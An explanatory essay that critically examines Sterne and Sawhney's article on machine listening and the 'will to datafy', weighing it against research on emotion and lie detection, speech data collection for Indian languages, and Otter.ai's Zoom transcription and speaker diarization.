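# Jonathan Sterne and Mehak Sawhney on Otter.ai and the politics of machine listening

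## What the article argues

*The Acousmatic Question and the Will to Datafy*, by Jonathan Sterne and Mehak Sawhney, is about what happens when computers listen to people speak. It appeared in the fall 2022 issue of *Kalfou*, an ethnic studies journal (volume 9, issue 2, pages 288–306). Sterne and Sawhney argue that demands for more inclusive speech technology, however well meant, also give companies and governments a reason to collect ever more recordings of people's voices. They base this argument on two cases, speech datasets for Indian languages and Otter.ai, a company whose software transcribed Zoom meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

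Sterne (1970–2025) taught at McGill University in Montreal. In *Professor Jonathan Sterne*, his colleagues Straw and Ross describe his 2003 book *The Audible Past* as field-defining for the study of sound. Sawhney was then a doctoral student at McGill working on audio surveillance in India. The University of Colorado's *Mehak Sawhney* page now lists her as an assistant professor of media studies.

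### Eidsheim's question

The first half of the title comes from the musicologist Nina Sun Eidsheim. "Acousmatic" describes a sound whose source the listener cannot see. The composer Pierre Schaeffer took the word from a legend in which Pythagoras taught his disciples from behind a curtain. In *The Race of Sound*, Eidsheim (2019) calls "Who is this?" the "acousmatic question" and argues that people ask it of every voice they hear, even when they can see the speaker. They ask because they expect to learn from the voice what the person essentially is. Eidsheim argues that people cannot learn this from a voice, and that this is exactly why they keep asking.

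Nina Sun Eidsheim sums up her alternative in three correctives. First, voice is collective, because a person's way of speaking comes from shared styles, training, and the surroundings that shape the body. Second, voice is cultural, because anyone could make far more vocal sounds than they ever use, and the people around them encourage some and discourage others. Third, the source of voice is the listener, who decides what the voice counts as.

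Children make a good test case because, before puberty, boys and girls show no statistically significant difference in larynx size or vocal tract length. They still learn to use different words, intonation and rhythm, and listeners hear the boy or girl they already expect. As examples of how this kind of listening harms adults, Eidsheim points to people who phone about a flat and do worse if they sound nonwhite, and to a lawyer in the O.J. Simpson case who asked a witness whether a voice had sounded like a Black man's. She calls an act of singing or speaking a "thick event", made of flesh, air, training and circumstance, which listeners reduce first to a sound and then to a category.

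Sterne and Sawhney take this over and ask what changes when people hand the question to a machine.

### From a voice to a guess

Sterne and Sawhney use "machine listening" to mean any automated processing of sound by computers, including speech recognition, speaker identification, emotion analysis, lie detection and medical diagnosis. They divide speech recognition into signal processing and data analysis.

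Signal processing starts at the microphone, which turns changes in air pressure into a changing voltage. A converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second (16,000 is a common rate for speech) and records each measurement as a number. Software then typically cuts the numbers into slices a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how much energy each slice has at different frequencies.

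Data analysis begins with a speech corpus, a collection of recordings paired with transcripts. From it a model learns which numerical patterns tend to go with which sounds or letters. Given a new recording $X$, the recogniser searches for the most probable sequence of words $W$. Classical systems split the search in two with Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X) = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

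Here $P(X \mid W)$ measures how well the sound fits a candidate sentence, and $P(W)$ measures how likely anyone is to say that sentence. Sterne and Sawhney are describing the second factor when they write that a recogniser predicts what speakers might say next from what they have already said. Many newer systems train a single neural network to estimate $P(W \mid X)$ directly, but they still output the best-scoring guess.

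Sterne and Sawhney say all this "thins" the thick event because it reduces listening to a mathematical average. Some systems literally compute an average. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) tested emotion classifiers that turn each moment of a clip into a row of 1,024 numbers. The simplest classifier averages the rows over the whole clip and passes the result to a small network that scores seven emotions.

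Transcription, though, requires this thinning. A good recogniser should produce the same text when a child and a hoarse old man say the same sentence, so it has to discard most of what makes either voice particular. Its task is to determine what was said, which is a different question from Eidsheim's. A program that sorts speakers by accent or mood needs the features that transcription discards. Sterne and Sawhney treat both as parts of one project because whoever holds a recording can analyse it again later for another purpose. A diagram that Sawhney drew after interviewing computer scientists in India shows a single voice signal branching into guesses about language, identity, emotion, truthfulness and health.

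### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. Machine listening treats a voice as a store of information about the speaker.
2. What it gets out of the voice is always a probabilistic guess.
3. When the guesses are wrong or uncertain, developers blame a badly tuned algorithm, or data that are incomplete or biased.
4. The remedy is therefore more data: more accents, more languages, more people.
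5. So calls for inclusion feed extraction, the taking of data from people who have little say in the matter and get little back.

Sterne and Sawhney criticize what they call ethical AI. When they were writing, Facebook and Google had already set up ethics boards, and universities had founded institutes. They complain that AI ethicists rarely say "no", a criticism the political theorist Langdon Winner made of bioethicists in 2003, in testimony to the US Congress on nanotechnology. They also cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who warns against treating big data as the place where inclusion happens. They think it is dangerous to believe that an algorithmic system could ever be unbiased, since any such system is also a social one.

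Eidsheim herself seems less wary of the language of bias. Du Plessis (2021) announced one of her lectures in *The Power of Listening to Voices* and quoted her comparing voice technologies to Kodak film that the manufacturer had calibrated for white skin. The lecture's title included a reference to rewriting algorithms for "just recognition". She seems to hope to repair machine listening, whereas Sterne and Sawhney would question the need for the technology.

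The second step is true of practically every system in use. The third needs a qualification, because some engineers have stopped treating uncertainty as a fault. Giordano and colleagues keep the full spread of listeners' opinions about a clip. If three people hear joy and two hear surprise, the model trains on 60% joy and 40% surprise. But recording the disagreement took 34,510 judgements from 829 listeners, so even this more modest approach supports step four.

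The main gap in the argument is between steps four and five. Collecting more data is extraction only if it is done on bad terms, and the first four steps don't establish the terms. The two case studies therefore have to show how "more data" leads to "extraction". A researcher can also share the worry and reject step four. Bird (2024), who works in language technology, argues in *Must NLP be Extractive?* against extending speech recognition to some 6,500 oral vernaculars and for developing it for the "contact languages" that their speakers use with outsiders.

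### A desire older than its tools

The will to datafy, the other half of the title, is Sterne and Sawhney's name for the desire to turn the world into data without limit. They argue that talk of inclusion, access and AI's inevitability makes this desire respectable. They distinguish it from datafication, the practical work of measuring and recording. The distinction builds on a passage in Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's 2013 book *Big Data*, which says that datafying anything requires the right tools and a desire to quantify and record. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger were enthusiastic about datafication, but Sterne and Sawhney treat the desire for it as something that needs explaining.

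Sterne and Sawhney call the desire "techno-colonial" because of both its techniques and its justification. They cite scholars who trace a line from colonial censuses and fingerprint collections to present-day databases. European empires described conquest as bringing civilisation and development to untapped places, and Sterne and Sawhney see a similar justification when a company presents unrecorded languages as a gap it is helping to fill. The comparison is fair as a point about rhetoric, but it shows much less about how much force is involved. A colonial subject could hardly decline the census, while some speakers today may be able to decline a recording. Sterne and Sawhney answer that many people cannot realistically opt out, which needs to be checked case by case.

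They also argue that these practices predate computers. Jennifer Stoever's book *The Sonic Color Line* describes how white Americans learned to sort voices by race, so that how someone sounded could stand in for skin colour even when they couldn't be seen. Brian Hochman's history of eavesdropping describes Civil War generals who travelled with telegraph tappers in the 1860s and police who tapped telephones from the 1890s. Karin Bijsterveld has studied the Stasi, the East German secret police, whose technicians trained themselves to identify speakers by ear and to pick out political patterns in their talk.

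This history is some of the better evidence for a "will" of any kind, because it shows that states wanted to know who was speaking long before they had good tools for finding out. It also keeps Sterne and Sawhney from romanticising human listening, and they warn against a neat contrast between authentic human listening and inauthentic machine listening. A reader might also draw the less convenient conclusion that withholding data from machine learning will not by itself stop anyone from listening in, since the Stasi did so with tape and patient work.

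### Two questions in one

Eidsheim opens her book with Juliet, who has heard fewer than a hundred words from the man below her balcony and asks, "Art thou not Romeo, and a Montague?" Juliet is asking both whether he is Romeo, the man whose voice she heard earlier, and whether he is a Montague, which concerns what kind of person he is and where he belongs.

Eidsheim's correctives mainly undermine questions such as what race a voice "is". Measuring a larynx can't settle that, because listeners bring the category with them. But whether two recordings share a speaker is a fact that doesn't depend on who is listening. A speaker verification program turns each recording into a list of numbers, computes how close the two lists are, and reports a match if the closeness passes a threshold. Testers who know the right answers can count its false matches and false rejections.

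Eidsheim denies that a voice is unique, and observes that it changes with training and health and that impersonators cross lines of age, gender and race. Those are good reasons to expect mistakes in identifying speakers, but they don't make identification impossible, and a system that is right most of the time is enough for a police force or a bank. In *We Otter Not*, a sound piece about speaker identification, Sterne judged the science behind voiceprints (sets of measurements meant to identify a speaker) to be neither very good nor accurate. That judgment is about error rates, so better engineering could overturn it, but engineering could not overturn the claim that a voice has no racial essence.

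The article shifts between the two senses, which weakens its argument. Sterne and Sawhney write that the sound of a voice alone will never be enough to determine identity, but they also fear that companies will track people by voice, which is most worrying if same-speaker matching works. They can reply that a bad match can hurt people too, since they describe the moment when a person's "data body" collides with the flesh-and-blood person, often violently. But the two dangers need different remedies. Accuracy tests can expose a system that misidentifies people, while a system that identifies them correctly needs rules about who may use it.

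### Emotion and lies

Sterne and Sawhney write of machine listening that "there is no evidence that it is effective at detecting affect or lies." They liken such guesses to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports them in some cases but not others, depending mostly on what "detecting emotion" means.

If recognizing emotion in speech means agreeing with other listeners, machines do it moderately well. Entrants in a contest at the 2025 Interspeech conference had to sort natural speech from podcasts into eight emotions, and their answers were compared with human annotators' labels. The contest drew 166 submissions (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *ABHINAYA*). The winning system reached 43% accuracy (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *MEDUSA*), while picking evenly at random among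 the eight labels would give 12.5%. It used automatic transcripts as well as the sound, so part of its success came from the words.

Acted emotion is easier to identify. Giordano and colleagues used 6,902 Italian clips, each labelled with the emotion the speaker was told to perform. A single listener named that emotion 66% of the time, and the most common answer among five listeners matched it 79% of the time. The best classifier identified it about 83% of the time on its test clips, averaged over the seven emotions. Predicting the listeners' answers was harder, and the best score was 75%.

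Sterne and Sawhney's case looks much stronger when the target is what a speaker privately feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast speech rated by listeners, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On how calm or excited a speaker was, their audio model agreed with outside observers at 0.48 and with the speakers themselves at 0.03. On how positive or negative the speakers felt, most models scored around 0.3. That figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker, but the text-based models consistently outperformed the audio model.

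The human observers' ratings of excitement also showed no agreement with the speakers' own. This clearly illustrates Eidsheim's third corrective, because models trained on listeners' labels learn what listeners hear. The result depends on the setting, though. With actors who rated themselves after watching their own recordings, the audio model reached 0.53 on excitement.

The evidence on lying is thinner, and the recent figures come from systems that analyze faces as well as voices. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report accuracies between 61% and 73% on three datasets of people lying in laboratories and on a game show, where answering "lying" every time would score about 50 to 54%. When they trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, the average fell to 60%. They also assembled 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*.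 Training and testing within one country, they averaged 63%, which is below the 67% they would get by always answering "lying", because two of every three contestants on that show are lying.

Huang and colleagues themselves warn that the datasets in this field are small and that models trained on them often learn spurious correlations. *SVC 2025* (2025), which set up a public lie-detection challenge, names transfer to new settings as the main remaining difficulty. None of this shows that lies can be detected from the voice alone.

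So "no evidence" is too strong for emotion as listeners hear it or actors perform it. It is close to right for private feelings inferred from sound alone. For lies, it is roughly right as practical advice, since police should not use a detector whose accuracy drops to 60% on strangers. Sterne and Sawhney's weaker claim in the same sentence, that people often deploy these systems as if they worked, needs no correction.

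### What would count against a will?

Sterne and Sawhney examine the desire behind datafication, and say they are not concerned with how hard it is or whether it succeeds. Because this desire can exist before the means to fulfil it, they can write about places where few people own smartphones and no company could track anyone continuously.

It also makes the will to datafy very hard to argue with as a concept, because it's difficult to think of corporate behaviour that would not fit. A company that profits from voice data shows this will, but so does one that earns nothing from its stored recordings, because they may make money one day. A company that collects very little may simply lack the infrastructure to collect more.

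Sterne and Sawhney claim that calls for access and inclusion propel the collection of data. Because this is a claim about causes, it isn't enough to defend "will" as an interpretive term that makes a pattern visible and isn't meant to predict anything. If Google would have gathered Indian speech anyway because it wants Indian customers, then dropping the language of inclusion would change little.

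A testable version of the argument might be that organisations that give inclusion as their aim collect more data than the aim requires, keep it for longer, or claim wider rights over it. Contracts, deletion policies and dataset licences could support or contradict this. It would count against the claim if a firm that could keep recordings deleted them after transcription, or if a language project stopped recording once its software served the speakers well enough. Sterne and Sawhney praise one service that shows such restraint, the Indian telephone network Mobile Vaani, so they evidently don't think the will to datafy governs everyone who builds voice technology.

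### Access, refusal and "Who is this for?"

Sterne and Sawhney do not dispute the value of speech recognition for specific tasks or for people who need it, and they call live transcription a lifeline for some disabled users. In a footnote, they report that Sterne turned on automatic transcription in his courses in 2020–2021, after explaining to his students what was wrong with it. They object to the inference that because the tool is useful, the present industry must supply it.

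Sterne and Sawhney respectfully discuss two positions that they describe as more radical than their own. Yeshimabeit Milner's 2019 pamphlet *Abolish Big Data* calls for dismantling the structures that concentrate the power of data in a few hands. The historian Joanna Radin asks researchers to accept it when Indigenous communities refuse to provide data. Sterne and Sawhney hesitate because refusing takes a security that many people lack, and some people need the information or the captions now. They add that businesses plan for this by removing alternatives and writing user agreements that obscure who gets what. Neville (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Machine Listening, Unsettled*, a Toronto dissertation that objects to developers who push technologies onto people without listening to them first.

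Sterne and Sawhney point to existing alternatives instead of abolition. Institutions could pay human transcribers fairly. Services for people who do not read could use interactive voice response (IVR), the telephone menus that play recorded messages and take keypad or simple spoken input. IVR need not turn anyone's speech into data.

Sterne and Sawhney end by adding a word to Eidsheim's question "Who is this?", making it "Who is this for?" This is a better question than the theory around it might suggest, because it gives an investigator specific things to look for. To find out whom a speech dataset or a captioning service is for, one has to ask who paid for it, who may use it, and what the people whose voices went into it got in return. A will defined apart from its results offers no such guidance.

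## Collecting speech data for Indian languages

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when it has too little digital text or transcribed speech for language software to work well in it, regardless of how many people speak it. Marathi has over 83 million speakers, but *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (2020), by Abraham, Goel and colleagues, reports only 168 hours of spoken Marathi in one of India's leading open collections. One reason for such gaps, according to *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019), is that the recordings are expensive to make and there is little commercial demand for them.

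Sterne and Sawhney distrust the label because it describes a shortage of data, and the obvious remedy is to collect more. They think the label has replaced older Western talk of "technological backwardness" as the justification for development projects. One example they give is Google's Next Billion Users, a programme to bring people in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa online through voice, video and "vernacular" languages, with slogans such as "Building for everyone, everywhere". They argue that companies such as Google and Microsoft collect speech in these languages either to win new customers or to store it in case it becomes useful. The motive is clearly commercial, but a company that wants Marathi speakers as customers has to build something that works in Marathi, so the motive alone doesn't show that the speakers lose out.

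Speech recognition software also needs text to learn which sentences are likely, which gives engineers a reason to digitise books and manuscripts. Sterne and Sawhney say that such projects are meant mainly to collect text and less to open libraries to the public. They cite *Unsung Challenges*, which describes low-income workers digitising handwritten Hindi and Marathi documents and presents the work as extra income for them. In *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019) built an app to test how accurately rural people new to digital devices could do this work. The work provides both income and data, but that doesn't show which the organisers care about more.

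Computer scientists also argue that recording endangered languages, many of which have no standard spelling, helps preserve them. Sterne and Sawhney reply that recording a community's speech doesn't guarantee that the community will ever get the recordings. Colonial sound archives have only recently begun to face that problem.

### A rupee a sentence

The article's main example is the Marathi study by Abraham and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research India. They wanted to know whether poor people new to smartphones could record speech as well as the university students whom such projects usually hire. They recruited 36 people, 12 in each of three places. The first was Amale, a tribal village without a mobile signal. The second was Shenda Park, a slum in Kolhapur where most families include someone affected by leprosy. Most of the participants there were unemployed or begging. The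 third was Mumbai, where the participants were female engineering students. Nobody in the Amale and Shenda Park groups had access to a smartphone, so the researchers lent them cheap ones.

Each participant had two weeks to read aloud 3,000 sentences from children's stories. The app showed one sentence at a time and let the reader record it, listen back and try again. It stored the recordings on the phone, and the researchers returned to collect them.

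Each participant earned one rupee per sentence, or 3,000 rupees (about $45) in all. Abraham and colleagues compare this with the 2,814 rupees that two weeks' work would earn at Maharashtra's minimum wage. That wage is for eight-hour days, though, and they don't report how long the recording took. Participants would have earned less than the minimum wage only if they spent more than two minutes and twenty seconds on each sentence. The average clip lasts just over four seconds, so their hourly pay was probably well above the minimum. The researchers still paid speakers only about $1,600 for 109 hours of speech, or roughly $15 per hour of audio.

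To check quality, they used software that tries to match each clip to the sentence the speaker was supposed to read. It relied on a model of Hindi sounds, because they had too little Marathi to train one from scratch. They then trained the model on most of the new recordings and tested it again on the rest.

| Group | Hours recorded | Clips matched before training | Clips matched after training |
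|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai students | 30.6 | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Amale villagers | 34.8 | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Kolhapur slum residents | 43.9 | 65.1% | 76.9% |

The villagers' clips improved most, by almost 18 percentage points, and both poorer groups ended up ahead of the students. Abraham and colleagues conclude that recordings by poor people are of comparable quality. That seems right for this purpose, but the test is easy because the software is given the expected sentences in advance. The researchers also don't say whether it had been trained on other clips by the same speakers. The software made mistakes too, as 24% of the clips were correct in the half hour of mismatched audio that the researchers listened to.

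In interviews, the villagers and slum residents were enthusiastic. An unemployed man in Kolhapur recalled paying outsiders to teach people English and said, "Now, you are giving us money so you can learn Marathi." A woman in Amale said she had been reading stories in the scraps of newspaper that traders wrapped around samosas. Many of the students called the work boring. The interviewers belonged to the team that was paying everyone, which may have made some people more polite.

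### Was it extraction?

Sterne and Sawhney see "soft coercion" in the study, because hungry people are unlikely to think much about their rights over their voice data. The details partly support them. Every participant in Amale and Kolhapur came from a household living on less than 27,000 rupees a year, so two weeks of reading paid at least a ninth of the household's annual income. Few people that poor would turn the work down. But the same is true of almost any decent job offered to a poor person, and withdrawing the offer would leave them poorer.

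Unlike most work, contributing voice data can't be undone. Abraham and colleagues obtained participants' consent and told them the recordings would be published online. They don't describe any way to withdraw a recording later, and withdrawal would have little effect once other people had downloaded it.

Sterne and Sawhney also object to sorting speakers by wealth and then comparing the quality of their speech. The comparison did serve employers, who could now hire from a much poorer workforce, and Abraham and colleagues say openly that they chose a pay rate future employers could afford. But without the wealth labels, nobody would have noticed that the villagers' recordings improved the software most. A better criticism is that the study can't isolate the effect of wealth, because the students were also younger, more educated, more urban and all female.

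The complaint that nothing will come back to the speakers is the strongest of the three. The researchers lent the phones only for the study, so the participants had no device on which to use a Marathi voice service. They received money and some stories to read. Abraham and colleagues also released the recordings for free, so the speakers have no claim on a company that profits from their speech. Navana Tech is a start-up that has collected spoken banking queries for banking apps. Its *Marathi Data Description* lists about 99 hours of Marathi from students, rural workers and urban workers, apparently from the same study.

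Still, Sterne and Sawhney go too far in writing that the benefits "will never travel back". Abraham and colleagues expected about 400 million Indians to get their first smartphone within three years. By 2026, in a test on telephone conversations, the best commercial system got fewer than one in ten Marathi words wrong, although nobody has shown how much the 109 hours contributed.

### A missed call

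As an alternative, Sterne and Sawhney recommend Mobile Vaani, a telephone service run by the Indian social enterprise Gram Vaani. A caller rings a local number, and the server cuts the call and rings back, so the caller pays nothing. The caller hears recorded messages and can press 1 to skip, 3 to like or 5 to record a reply, according to *Gram Vaani* (2024) by GSMA, the mobile operators' association. People leave local news, farming questions, complaints about welfare payments, songs and poems. Moderators listen to each message before publishing it. The service works on the most basic phone and for people who can't read, but GSMA points out that it excludes people with hearing impairments.

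Non-profit organisations provide most of the income, according to Gram Vaani's *The Mobile Vaani Manifesto* (2021). They buy access to the platform for campaigns on subjects such as health or farming, and the small profits support about 20 rural groups that pay nothing. GSMA's *Connected Society* (2016) also mentions government clients. The manifesto contrasts the service with Facebook and promises that it needs no registration and "does not collect any personal details". That can't be literally true of the whole system, which needs a caller's number to ring back, but using a number this way is very different from building advertising profiles.

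Sterne and Sawhney write that such services "do not necessarily datafy speech", but in this case the operator did. In February 2022, *1111 HOURS HINDI ASR CHALLENGE 2022* (Udupa, 2022) announced a contest to build speech recognition from Gram Vaani's recordings. *Gram Vaani ASR Challenge on spontaneous telephone speech recordings* (Bhanushali, Bridgman and colleagues, 2022) describes the release of about 1,108 hours of messages that callers had left on Mobile Vaani. Of these, 1,000 hours were chosen at random from some 11,000 hours of untranscribed speech that Gram Vaani had collected. Paid crowd workers transcribed part of the release and labelled recordings by the speaker's gender, age group and accent, and by whether the speaker sounded happy, normal, sad or serious.

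Sterne and Sawhney call it phrenology when machines produce labels much like these. Bhanushali and colleagues don't mention asking callers for consent to this use, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe getting speakers' consent and paying them. Judging by these papers, the project that Sterne and Sawhney criticise treated its speakers better in this respect than the one they praise.

A farmer who complains about a missing welfare payment wants an official to hear it, and may not expect a stranger to label how sad he sounds. In Gram Vaani's defence, the callers chose to speak on a public platform, and the release contains only messages that moderators accepted for publication. The licence on OpenSLR's *1111 Hours Hindi ASR Challenge* (2022) allows free academic use but requires companies to ask Gram Vaani for permission. GSMA describes volunteers discussing data privacy with communities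 and refers to voice datasets "provided by communities".

The timing partly excuses Sterne and Sawhney. They checked the manifesto and the terms of use in June 2021 and exchanged emails with Aaditeshwar Seth of Gram Vaani, who later became one of the contest paper's authors. The contest opened the following February, and their article appeared in the autumn. But there were signs of what was coming, since Seth was also an author of *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (Khullar, Panjal and colleagues, 2021), a paper about using AI to help the moderators.

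The contrast still holds, but more narrowly. A voice service for people who can't read doesn't need speech recognition to be useful, as Mobile Vaani showed for years. But once a service stores thousands of hours of speech, someone will find a reason, possibly a good one, to train software on it. GSMA reports that Gram Vaani uses automatic transcription to match callers' questions with existing answers. As of 2024, this worked only in Hindi, at an estimated 70% accuracy, and moderators corrected the errors. Gram Vaani wanted to extend it to other languages and saw its own recordings as the way to do so.

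But more recordings don't always help much. In the contest organisers' trials, models first trained on the 1,000 untranscribed hours got about 36% of words wrong on the development set, while the best model trained only on the 100 transcribed hours got 30% wrong. The models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra recordings, but the results don't clearly support releasing the untranscribed hours.

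### The cost of not being understood

The case for collecting speech rests on what happens to people whom the software can't understand. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations between 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. They used a version of word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

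$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it missed, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words. Bhogale and colleagues accepted several spellings of a word, since strict matching would count valid spellings as errors.

These are the percentages for four of the systems. Sarvam is an Indian company, and Indic Conformer is an openly available model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat.

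| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Indic Conformer | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 33.9 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 55.6 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 72.5 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 97.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 60.4 |

Bhogale and colleagues treat an error rate of 20% as a rough limit for practical use. The average rate across four systems ranged from about 4% in the northern district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south. Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu faced rates of 55% to 65%. At those rates, people have little hope of dictating a message or asking a voice assistant a question. If a bank or a welfare office replaces its clerks with such a system, these speakers lose the service.

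Bird's proposal to develop speech technology for widely shared contact languages and leave small oral ones alone doesn't solve this. Malayalam and Odia are state languages with tens of millions of speakers, so needing speech recognition in either is ordinary.

Income made little difference in this test, and the software made slightly more errors with higher earners. This counts against the assumption that software always fails the poor most, but the sample limits what the result can tell us. Contributors needed a phone and an internet connection, which ruled out people like the villagers of Amale in 2020, and the researchers discarded the worst audio. *Vimarsha* (2026), a later test of ten systems in all 22 languages recognised by India's constitution, did find clear demographic gaps as well as regional ones.

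Local recordings seem to reduce these gaps. In *VAANI*, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Hindi models on speech from single states and found that each did better in nearby states than in distant ones. So a large amount of Delhi Hindi is a poor substitute for recordings from Bihar. This finding is the best answer to Sterne and Sawhney's suspicion of "more data", because it shows whose speech is missing and what adding it achieves.

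### What speakers sign

Indian researchers have responded with collections far larger than anything the article discusses. Pulikodan and colleagues list *IndicVoices* (2024), which covers the 22 constitutionally recognised languages, at 19,550 hours. Their own project, Vaani, is a collaboration between the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park and Google DeepMind. It has released about 31,270 hours in 109 languages, some of which have no script of their own. Coordinators travelled through 165 districts and asked 158,441 people to describe pictures for up to 15 minutes each. Vaani is separate from Mobile Vaani, although several of its researchers also helped to run the Gram Vaani contest.

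Participants in the VAANI project signed a form "transferring ownership of the data" and allowing its distribution without restrictions. Sterne and Sawhney's worry about people giving up rights to their voices therefore fits this project better than the Marathi study they directed it at. Such broad rights could be a sign of the will to datafy in practice. They also have an innocent explanation, since researchers can't easily give a dataset away if 158,441 people each keep a claim on it. Free release also lets universities and small firms compete with Google. Indic Conformer's results on Odia, where it beats Gemini 3 Pro, suggest that free release has some value.

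The release includes each speaker's gender, district and postcode with the audio. The collectors also checked residence against identity documents and the phone's location. These checks help ensure that a recording comes from the place it is meant to represent, but they also required people to identify themselves thoroughly to be included. By contrast, under Bhashini's *Terms of Use*, members of the public who contribute voice recordings to a government site can choose whether to give details such as age group and gender.

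For Voice of India, by contrast, Bhogale and colleagues obtained informed consent and paid contributors, though they don't say how much. They have released only part of the recordings, mainly so that developers can't tune their software to the test.

Better pay is the most direct response to the charge of extraction. Karya, the project that Abraham and colleagues extended for their study, has since become an organisation that sells data work and promises workers a share of the proceeds from reselling their data. *Annotated Speech Corpus for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2022) used Karya's app to record 40 speakers of Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi. Karya also supplied recordings to the VAANI project, whose dataset is free to download and so produces no resale income to share with workers.

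Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gives control to the community instead. It gathered recordings of the Māori language from its audience and licenses them only to projects that benefit Māori people. This addresses the complaint that communities get nothing back. But it depends on an institution that speakers trust to decide for them, and it's hard to imagine one for 83 million Marathi speakers, who are divided by caste, class and region. Without such an institution, the result tends to resemble Gram Vaani's licence, which requires companies to get permission from the enterprise rather than the callers.

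Neither pay nor community control protects people who never made a recording. A system trained on volunteers' Bhojpuri recordings can transcribe any Bhojpuri speaker's phone calls, including those of people who would have refused to take part. Contributors who agree to the use of their own voices can't consent to this on other people's behalf.

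## Otter.ai and the transcription of Zoom meetings

The article's second case concerns university staff and students across North America, who nominally had more choice than the villagers of Amale. In 2020 and 2021 they met on Zoom, and many read captions that relied on Otter.ai, a Californian transcription company. Sterne and Sawhney call the mass collection of voiceprints during the pandemic "one of the great data heists in human history". They write that Otter.ai extracted profiles of millions of speakers from Zoom conversations. This accusation is more specific than any they make about India, and it depends on technical facts that they mostly had to infer.

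### Captions and who needed them

Zoom users could turn on Zoom's built-in captions or connect their own Otter.ai accounts. The built-in captions went to a few test universities first. The University of Illinois told its Zoom users in *Live Transcription on Zoom* that the free feature was "built using Otter.ai technology" and still in beta. Oberlin College's *Live Transcript will now be available in Zoom!* announced that the captions would be available on 5 February 2021 and described a partnership between Zoom and Otter.ai. Indiana University also named Otter.ai as the software behind the feature.

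Universities presented the captions as a matter of inclusion, as one would expect from the article. UC Irvine wrote in *Zoom Live Transcript Option* that the feature "allows us to be inclusive of all members of the UCI community". The University of Minnesota's *Zoom* guide recommends captions for people in noisy places, people without headphones, English learners, and anyone who benefits from hearing and reading at once. Sterne and Sawhney add people with ADHD and people who are hard of hearing.

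Automatic captions are least useful to deaf participants, who need captions most. UW-Madison warned its users that automatic transcripts are usually about 70–80% accurate, so two or three words in ten may be wrong. A deaf student can't check a strange caption against the sound, as a hearing student who is still learning English can. Minnesota therefore tells staff not to use automatic captions as an "accommodation", the arrangement a university owes to a particular person with a disability. Boston University requires a live captioner, or whatever else the person's documents specify, for anyone with a documented need for captions. At these two universities, then, software was not supposed to replace human captioners for the people with the strongest claim to them, and mainly gave captions to everybody else.

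### Where the audio went

When a host connected an Otter.ai account to Zoom, the company received the meeting's audio. The University of Virginia's *Optional Otter/Zoom Direct Integration* describes a red "LIVE" sign that showed participants Otter had begun recording. Santa Monica College required hosts to tell everyone that Otter was recording the audio. In May 2021 the company introduced Otter Assistant, a bot that reads the user's calendar and joins Zoom meetings automatically, according to Tech Newsday's *'Otter Assistant' Can Automatically Transcribe Zoom Calls* (2021).

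It is harder to establish whether Zoom's built-in captions involved sending audio to Otter.ai. Sterne and Sawhney state as fact that Zoom's audio went to servers Otter.ai rented from Amazon, but they cite nothing for the upload itself. In a footnote they add that they don't know whether Zoom users could avoid sharing their voices with Otter.ai. Phrases such as "built using Otter.ai technology" could also mean that Zoom ran Otter.ai's software on its own machines.

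A thread on Zoom's forum gives the article slight support. In December 2021, a customer asked how the live transcription service worked and how secure it was (jornartan, 2021, *Closed Captioning Security*). A Zoom employee eventually replied with information on Otter.ai. This suggests that Otter.ai handled the data, though the employee may have confused the built-in captions with the connected accounts. The upload is therefore plausible but unproven, and even if it happened, Otter.ai could have transcribed the audio without keeping it.

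### From "Speaker 1" to a voiceprint

Sterne and Sawhney's main evidence that Otter.ai profiles speakers is that its transcripts label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". To produce such labels, software typically cuts a recording into short segments and uses a neural network to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train the network to give similar vectors to segments from the same person. Real vectors usually contain a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the method:

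| Segment | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) |
| B | (0.3, 0.8) |
| C | (0.8, 0.3) |
| D | (0.2, 0.9) |

A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Segments A and C score 0.99, and so do B and D. No other pair scores above 0.66. If the software groups segments that score over 0.8, it will label A and C "Speaker 1" and B and D "Speaker 2". This grouping is called speaker diarization, and it doesn't require knowing who anyone is. The program could delete all four vectors after the meeting without changing the transcript.

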